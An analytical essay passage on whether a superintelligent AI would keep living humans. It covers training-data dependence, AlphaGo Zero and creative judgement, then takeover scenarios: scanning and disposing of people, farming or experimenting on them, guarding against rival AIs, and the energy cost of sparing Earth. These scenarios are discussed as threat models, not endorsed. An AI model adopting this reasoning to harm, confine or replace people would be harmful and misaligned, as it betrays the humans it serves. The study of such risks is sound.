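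Too much synthetic text still harms models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance fell by 8–15% once the synthetic share passed 30%, and that larger models tolerated about twice the share that smaller ones did. Xie and Hu's review, however, cites research in which larger models were more prone to collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that models trained on an accumulating mixture avoid collapse but do worse than models trained only on real data.

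New human text is therefore worth having, but it is getting harder to identify. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, a share that had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog-walking services, and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer who wants text that is almost certainly human can use copies of the web from before 2022, but those copies contain no newer writing.

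### Learning without human examples

Even if human text is the best text to train on, a machine may be able to learn from something other than text. The classic example is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict expert human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how this worked. Given a board position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. After each game, training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's moves and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes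 the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had a similar design but had also learned from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn about "ladders", one of the first things human beginners learn. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the new method as "no longer constrained by the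 limits of human knowledge" in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend this idea to AI in general. They expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (TechTalks, 2025) summarises the argument that progress based only on human data is slowing down.

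Developers have already moved some way in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as general training on text, or more. Many of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem on one attempt in ten. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. The developer can keep the correct solutions, discard the rest and train the next model on what remains. Unlike copying a die, this adds information the model did not have, because the check identifies which attempts were correct.

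In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had found. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, written in a form that a computer can check line by line.

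These systems still started from human writing, and they may have inherited its limits. Genewein and colleagues think a current model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, an AI might need more than its own reasoning to reach entirely new ideas. They suggest having AI form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the physical world. Scientific instruments such as telescopes would help more with that than new literature would.

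People might still be useful to an AI because they think differently from it and from one another. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more varied advice, using less energy, by designing many different AI minds. They point to chess, where a person teamed with an AI plays better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

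### Who can judge a novel

AlphaGo Zero could learn without people because the rules of Go determine who has won. Proofs are similar, since a computer can check each step. No program can check whether a novel is moving, and if the novel is meant to move people, their reactions are the only final test. Automated judges, such as the reward models that barely beat chance on creative writing, are a poor substitute so far.

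Genewein and colleagues draw much the same distinction between scientific and artistic creativity. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three types of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing style or set of rules, and creating a new way of thinking. AlphaGo's most celebrated move against Lee Sedol was exploration, because it was new but still followed the rules of Go, while Cubism was a new way of thinking. In science, an AI could show that a new way of thinking was worthwhile by making better predictions. They argue that to do the equivalent in art, a superintelligence would need a deep understanding of current human culture, its history and how people's emotional tendencies are changing.

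An AI that wanted to make art that matters to people would have to keep checking its work with them. Two AIs could write stories for each other, each learning to write what the other liked, and improve by their own standards for millions of rounds, but nothing would keep those standards close to those of human readers. AlphaGo Zero's openings also drifted away from human ones, but the rules of Go still determined whether each change was an improvement. An AI that didn't aim to please people could let its standards drift.

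An AI can meet standards that humans set, and blind comparisons suggest that current AI often does. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers with graduate training to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in an excerpt of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also trained a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

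The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers would choose the AI's excerpt. The figures for specially trained models are the study's own estimates, and the others follow from its odds ratios.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, quality | 27 | 58 |
| Trained writers, match to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
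| General readers, quality | 57 | 70 |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 51 | 80 |

The trained writers' eight-to-one preference for human prose over prose from the AI that had only instructions is a ratio of two odds, which means they chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which has a very similar design, reports 82.7%, but it counts majority votes, which exaggerate a lead. It also found that both groups preferred the AI's writing after the AI had the special training.

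Special training removed habits that had given the AI's writing away, such as frequent clichés. A leading AI detector caught 97% of the excerpts from models that were only given instructions, but 3% of those from specially trained models. This makes it harder for developers to keep machine-written text out of future training data.

The comparison has limits. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether an AI could write a coherent novel. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which most novelists don't want to do. General readers hardly agreed about quality, so there may be no single popular taste for an AI to satisfy. Still, AI companies have long since replaced the models used. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds newer ones competitive with people at generating ideas and at creative writing, though it notes that creativity like that of Cubism remains hard to test.

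The specially trained models beat living writers because they had learned from books that other people had written. Those books were essential, but they were all finished before the training began, and a small number was enough. Across the 30 authors, the amount of text available made almost no difference to how well the AI did.

### What dependence on human work would protect

AI companies depend on human writing at present, but this has not led them to protect writers. In a copyright case that Chakrabarty and his colleagues describe, a judge noted that Anthropic had acquired at least seven million books from two pirate libraries. The company also cut millions of printed books from their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the originals.

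Training a model on one author's works and using it to produce 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the study's human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. If companies generate text this way instead of paying writers, fewer people may be able to make a living from the kind of work that later models could learn from. Each company would benefit if writers stayed in business, but each would rather have someone else pay them. A single superintelligent agent could not rely on others to pay writers, so it might support them better if it needed their work.

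A superintelligent agent might not need people to keep writing even if model collapse turned out to be severe. Collapse affects new models that learn from the output of old ones, and a finished model does not get worse because people stop writing. An agent that already understood *Persuasion* could keep that understanding, or copy it exactly, for as long as its hardware lasted. It would risk collapse only if it built successors from scratch, and then it could train them on the human writing it had archived. If its goals had nothing to do with human audiences, it could also train them on experiments and problems with checkable answers.

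An agent that made art for people would have a more lasting need for them. It could learn from its archive what earlier readers enjoyed, and it could probably predict a good deal about the next generation's tastes, but it would have to show people the work to find out whether its predictions were right. It would need them only as readers, though, since it could do all the writing itself.

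## Whether living people would be kept, and in what condition

A superintelligent agent that needed human readers, or valued anything else human culture provides, would still have to decide how many people to keep, where to keep them and how much of their lives to control. Even if people have something it wants, it may restrict how they live or not keep them alive.

### The replacement argument

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares extend their example of an AI that loves symmetry to one with a taste so peculiar that it ranks human bodies above anything else it could build. They argue that it would still have no reason to favour the people now alive, because it could clone the most symmetrical of them or engineer new people who suited it better. It would also have no reason to let people roam free, because a farm would hold more of them for the same resources.

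An AI that values symmetry would leave people alone only if human beings were the best possible source of symmetry, the people now alive were the best human beings for the purpose, and freedom were the best way to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would take far too many lucky coincidences. They apply the same reasoning to an AI that values truth or beauty, although those values sound safer.

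The argument covers almost anything an agent could measure. Write q(x) for the amount of some valued quality that the agent gets by using its resources in a particular way, x. If it values nothing else, it leaves people free only if

q(free people) ≥ q(x) for every other available x

The alternatives to keeping people include every machine and creature that a superintelligence could build with the same resources. If q measures compression progress, for example, people have to compete with a machine that generates random-looking data from a hidden seed and then reveals the seed.

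People have the advantage of already existing. Suppose they supply 10 units a year of whatever the agent wants, while a factory on the same land would supply 11 but use up 100 units to build. The factory's extra output would take a century to make up for that, so the agent would keep the people only if it planned less than a century ahead.

The argument is about most possible goals. An AI trained on human writing could end up with a goal that refers to people, and the argument does not apply to some goals of that kind. A mother who wants her daughter to be happy would not exchange her for a more musical child, because no other child's happiness would satisfy that wish. An agent that cared about particular people, or about the history that produced them, would be just as hard to satisfy with a substitute.

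In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023) considers human brains equivalent, in the kinds of computation they can do, to many natural systems and even to simple programs. He thinks people are special only because of their particular history and the knowledge their civilisation has accumulated. He adds that this is special "at least to us", so the agent would have to share that attachment to value people for it.

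An agent that valued human irrationality, art and literature might still not keep anyone alive, because an archive can preserve human history so far. An attachment to particular individuals does not guarantee them a good life either. A butterfly collector may want one particular specimen and still pin it to a board. In a comment under his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that an AI that cares slightly about "something kinda like humans" might build an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he would not count as sparing anyone. To leave people living freely, the agent would also have to care how those people want to live.

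### Records and simulations

An agent that wanted to learn from people would compare keeping them alive with keeping records of them. At six bits for each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, scans of eight billion brains would take up 4.8 × 10²⁴ bits. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits per gram, so the scans would need less than three tonnes of it. Nobody knows whether six bits per synapse would capture a person, but even records a thousand times as detailed would weigh under 3,000 tonnes. Living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes in total.

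Scott Alexander predicts on Astral Codex Ten that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations. Most of the simulations would be crude. The city-building game SimCity represents its citizens as little more than a bundle of preferences about traffic, and Alexander suggests the AI might do the same if that taught it enough.

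Two ideas from the theory of computation might seem to favour keeping the originals. One is *logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. Describe the object as a string of bits, x, and feed a computer random programs. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

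Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps account for less than a millionth of the probability of producing x, so x almost certainly took more than t steps to produce.

A long row of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program can print it, and so is a series of coin tosses, because a program can copy it out. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain without a long evolution. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. If novels are deep, an agent could not quickly produce anything like them from nothing.

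In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose that any intelligent being, including a machine or an extraterrestrial, could value this kind of complexity for its own sake. They want such beings to preserve it, increase it, and support anything else that does the same. On their account, a symphony and a human life are both valuable because both embody so much computation, and killing someone is wrong because it destroys a structure that nobody could easily rebuild.

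But a record can be as deep as the thing it records. Bennett counts books, fossils and dead bodies as complex objects, although they are inert. He adds in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that copying something barely changes its depth, and that a small fragment can hold evidence of a whole history, as one DNA molecule does of evolution. Vidal and Delahaye say that two identical books are hardly deeper than one, so destroying one of a hundred copies matters less than destroying the last. By that rule, once an agent had a complete enough scan of a person, the living person would add little depth except through what they did next.

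An agent that valued only depth would also have no special interest in human history. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's past with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The world that resulted would be about as deep as this one, though it might never have contained an Austen. Vidal and Delahaye offer the first million digits of π as another deep string, and a computer can produce those without any help from people. (Bennett is more cautious about π, since nobody has proved that its digits are deep. No general method can calculate logical depth exactly, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes, so the agent would have to rely on estimates.)

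Wolfram's *computational irreducibility* concerns what happens next, whereas logical depth concerns histories that have already run. He argues that for many systems no formula predicts the outcome, and the only way to learn it is to go through every step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says this limit applies to AIs as much as to people. If human culture is irreducible, even a superintelligence could not work out the novels of 2400 without running the history that leads to them.

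The agent could run that history on a computer, though. Irreducibility prevents it from skipping steps, but the steps needn't happen in living people. Wolfram also finds irreducibility in the weather and in very simple programs, so irreducibility gives an agent no reason to prefer human history to weather. Human culture may also be less irreducible than it looks, since Wolfram suspects that brains specialise in "fundamentally shallow computations". Even irreducible systems, he holds, always have some features an observer can predict, and those might be all the agent needs.

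Living people have a clearer advantage over a simulation when exact details matter. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and a computer that tracked every one would probably need more atoms than the body has. Small errors would also grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the simulated history no longer resembled the real one. An agent that wanted to know what these particular people will write would therefore do best to leave them alone and wait, though it could use a rough simulation to learn what people like them tend to write.

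A detailed enough simulation might contain people with lives of their own. Alexander doubts that his curious AI would care whether they were conscious. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does not count people as dead if they agree to continue as uploads (computer emulations of their brains). An agent could give uploads as much freedom as anyone has now, or switch them off after each experiment.

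### The cost of sparing the Earth

Sparing the Earth looks almost free. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres at a distance of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the same distance:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An agent that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the small size of this loss would not give the agent a reason to accept it. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he would not send someone $77 just because he could afford it. The loss would also be large in absolute terms, since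 the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much power as human civilisation uses.

An easygoing AI might stop collecting energy once it had enough. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect anyone for long, because companies make more money from AIs that work tenaciously and will keep building them. An easygoing AI might also build a tenacious one to do its work.

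The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, draws the opposite conclusion from how little an AI would give up by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference for sparing people could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would willingly spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

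Yudkowsky and Christiano answer different questions. Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Sun gives an agent no reason to spare people, and Christiano argues that an agent with even a slight reason to spare them could easily do so. It matters a great deal what the agent has a slight reason to keep, because some ways of keeping human culture take far less energy than others. The table gives rough figures for eight billion people. It assumes, as Yudkowsky does, that a body runs on 100 watts. It also assumes that a simulated brain needs the same 20 watts as a real one, and that the agent can supply either without waste.

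| What the agent keeps | Continuous power | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain scans in storage | Almost none | Almost none |
| Everyone as a simulation | 160 gigawatts | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Everyone's living body | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the Earth's sunlight | 174 million gigawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Redwood Research instead measures the resources required as a share of everything the AIs could ever acquire, but ranks the options in the same order. Preserving the Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth, keeping people alive in some other way would use less than that, and keeping them only as uploads might use a trillionth. An agent with a slight wish for human culture to survive could satisfy it completely with the stored scans and a library. It would have a reason to keep more only if it wanted something that living people add to the record.

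It is also hard to say how weak an AI's reason to keep people alive can be and still be enough. One reader of Redwood Research's essay imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But if it could eventually reach 10²¹ stars, and slowing its expansion enough to keep people alive meant losing a billionth of them, it would lose a trillion stars, so it would not slow down. Losing a billionth of the stars would matter much less to an agent whose interest in more stars soon fades, as people's interest in more money often does, than to one that values every star equally.

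Even if keeping people alive took few enough resources for the AI to do it, they would get little more than survival. In the reader's example, the AI gains only 10 points by giving people their own star, so it would always keep the star for itself.

Redwood Research lists several situations in which a weak motive to keep people alive fails. A very impatient agent might not accept the delay, which according to the essay would probably be less than a month. If the agent discounted the future by 5% a year, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month, roughly four million times as much as a billionth. AIs racing one another for resources might be unable to wait. An agent might also never get round to something that mattered so little to it, just as people and organisations often neglect things that matter little to them.

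The essay nevertheless gives about an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting any reward they might expect from others for doing so. The reader who proposed the star example put the chance at no more than 10–15%. Both figures are guesses that nobody can test yet.

### Keeping the choice open

An agent might have to choose whether to keep living people long before it knows what they add to a record. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open when the alternative cannot be undone. Knowledge-seeking agents have a reason to care about it, and an agent with any other goal might too.

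Suppose that keeping people alive for another century uses resources worth 1 to the agent, and that there is a 1% chance it will discover by then a use for them worth 1,000. The expected benefit is 10, so it should keep them, even though it will probably never need them. Now suppose it also has a record that would serve just as well in 95% of the cases where people turned out to be useful. Living people then add only

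0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5

which is less than the 1 they use up. The agent should keep the record and let the people go.

Van Belle reasons similarly in what he calls the insurance principle. He suggests that higher sentient beings would protect older species because certain qualities could disappear with them. This would matter most if machines without bodies could not fully reproduce human experience, because a record would then be a poor substitute. In the example, if the record covered only half the cases, living people would add 5 and be worth keeping. Van Belle is highly confident in the principle, though he admits he has no empirical evidence for any principle on his list. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of less sentient species.

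Option value also depends on whether the loss would be permanent. Bennett describes a flask of sterile nutrient that would take an immense time to produce life by itself. If one bacterium is added, its descendants soon fill the flask. Most of the complexity was already present in that first cell. A superintelligent agent could similarly store frozen embryos, a library, and films of people doing everything people do, then raise a new population whenever it wanted one.

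The new people would not be the ones who had died, and their culture would be a revival rather than a continuation. An agent would keep everyone alive as a safeguard only if it cared about that difference. Otherwise it could choose a safeguard that takes far fewer resources, such as keeping a few thousand people in one valley or storing frozen embryos.

### Being useful to a superintelligence

Some optimists hope that people and AI would benefit each other, and compare people's position to that of honeybees. People could wipe out honeybees, which sometimes sting them, but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate crops. A bee that had foreseen human technology and expected people to exterminate bees would have been wrong.

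The comparison with bees is less comforting when applied to free people. Beekeepers take the honey, breed the queens and drive the hives from orchard to orchard. Many wild bees also pollinate crops, but people have taken much less care of them. Even honeybees are safe only while they are the cheapest pollinators, and engineers have been working on robots that could replace them.

Economists have a more general argument for trade, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries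 save time, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

The law of comparative advantage assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land, so it does not show that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking it over. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work often earned too little to pay for their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

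People could survive by trade only if they produced more for the agent with the sunlight they use than the agent could produce with it directly. According to an essay on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's already often diagnose patients less well than the AI does alone. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take people apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner.

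If the agent wanted art that only people could supply, it would need living artists, but it could own them instead of buying work from free people. Collectors pay more for handmade pots than for identical ones from a factory, and an agent with similar tastes could not satisfy those tastes by making its own pots.

Redwood Research considers the possibility that aliens who care about humanity would reward an AI for keeping it alive. A stored record might be enough for aliens who only wanted to study humanity, but not for aliens who insisted on living, unharmed people.

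### How the agent would treat the people it kept

Farmers have long kept animals for what they produce. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, lay about a dozen eggs a year, while commercial hens lay around 300. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farmers also bred chickens for meat, and that some of these chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Even farmers who are fond of their cattle decide which ones may mate. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, which would remove the main reason for keeping most cattle.

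Farmers look after their animals' health when illness reduces the yield. Pressure for better conditions than that comes mainly from people who care about the animals as well as what they produce. An agent that valued people only for their poems would likewise feed its poets and treat their illnesses. It would also have reason to breed poets who write faster, keep them from other work, and stop caring for those who had run out of ideas.

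An agent that valued people as subjects of research could treat them worse still. Alexander, who compares people in this position to fruit flies, imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. Statistics gives some support to an even split. If individuals in each group vary equally, with variance σ², the variance of the measured difference between groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

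σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For 100 people, the variance of the difference between two group means is 0.04σ² with two groups of 50 and about 0.11σ² with groups of 90 and 10, where σ² is the variance within each group. But an efficient experimenter would not need billions of subjects. Alexander suggests that the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and do the rest by simulation.

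A collector would want people to stay as they were. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares mention exotic futures in which an AI keeps emulations of people and occasionally runs them in a controlled setting. The most plausible story they know of in which humanity survives begins with an AI that keeps records of the people it has killed. Its probes eventually meet aliens, who buy a copy and run the people in it for their own purposes. The people in this alien zoo could then debate whether everyone had really died, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

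An agent with a weak preference for people's survival might do only the minimum to keep them alive. Redwood Research describes one that keeps people alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans and destroys the rest of life on Earth. The people in the shelter could still write novels, but they could no longer go to the sea.

### Whether living culture needs free people

Captive people might not produce anything worth having. The GitHub user danieltjw develops this idea into an "Interesting World hypothesis", arguing that an independent AI must be curious to remain intelligent. It would therefore want a stimulating environment, and would give people more autonomy because autonomous people make the world richer. If the hypothesis is right, the AI's own interests would stop it from harming people or the biosphere they depend on.

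An agent that wants people to surprise it has to leave them something to decide. Suppose a writer is equally likely to choose any of eight plots. The agent learns 3 bits of information when it sees the choice. If it forbids four of the plots, it learns 2 bits, and if it dictates the plot, it learns none.

But the agent need not give people freedom in everything. It could let a writer choose any plot while controlling where they live, what they eat and whether they have children. It might also learn more by interfering. Some biases show up only when an experimenter changes people's circumstances, and studying how exile affects poetry requires poets in exile. An agent curious about people could therefore keep some of them free and others not.

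History also suggests that culture can survive without freedom. Mikhail Bulgakov wrote *The Master and Margarita* in Stalin's Soviet Union, with little hope of publishing it. At Theresienstadt, where the Nazis held tens of thousands of Jews, prisoners gave concerts and the composer Viktor Ullmann wrote an opera. The Nazis used the camp's cultural life to deceive Red Cross visitors in June 1944, but its usefulness to them did not save Ullmann, whom they deported to Auschwitz and murdered that October.

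An agent would have a better reason to leave people free if it valued what they do when nobody steers them. Any interference would then spoil what it valued, much as feeding wild wolves spoils a study of how they hunt. This reason would protect living people only if the agent also wanted their culture to continue, since otherwise an archive would be enough, and wanted real people rather than a simulation. It would also have to value the whole of people's lives, or it could still control whatever had no effect on their art.

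Free people might still fare badly under such an agent. Wardens who want a nature reserve to stay wild let the lions eat the antelopes. An agent that wanted to see how human culture developed by itself would likewise let a war or a plague run its course, unless it also cared about the people.

The sunlight calculation also omits a risk of leaving people free. Soares observes that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human being would still use far less than a trillionth of the agent's resources. If that is right, the agent could leave people free in most respects, including what they write in their novels, as long as its guards stopped them from building a rival.
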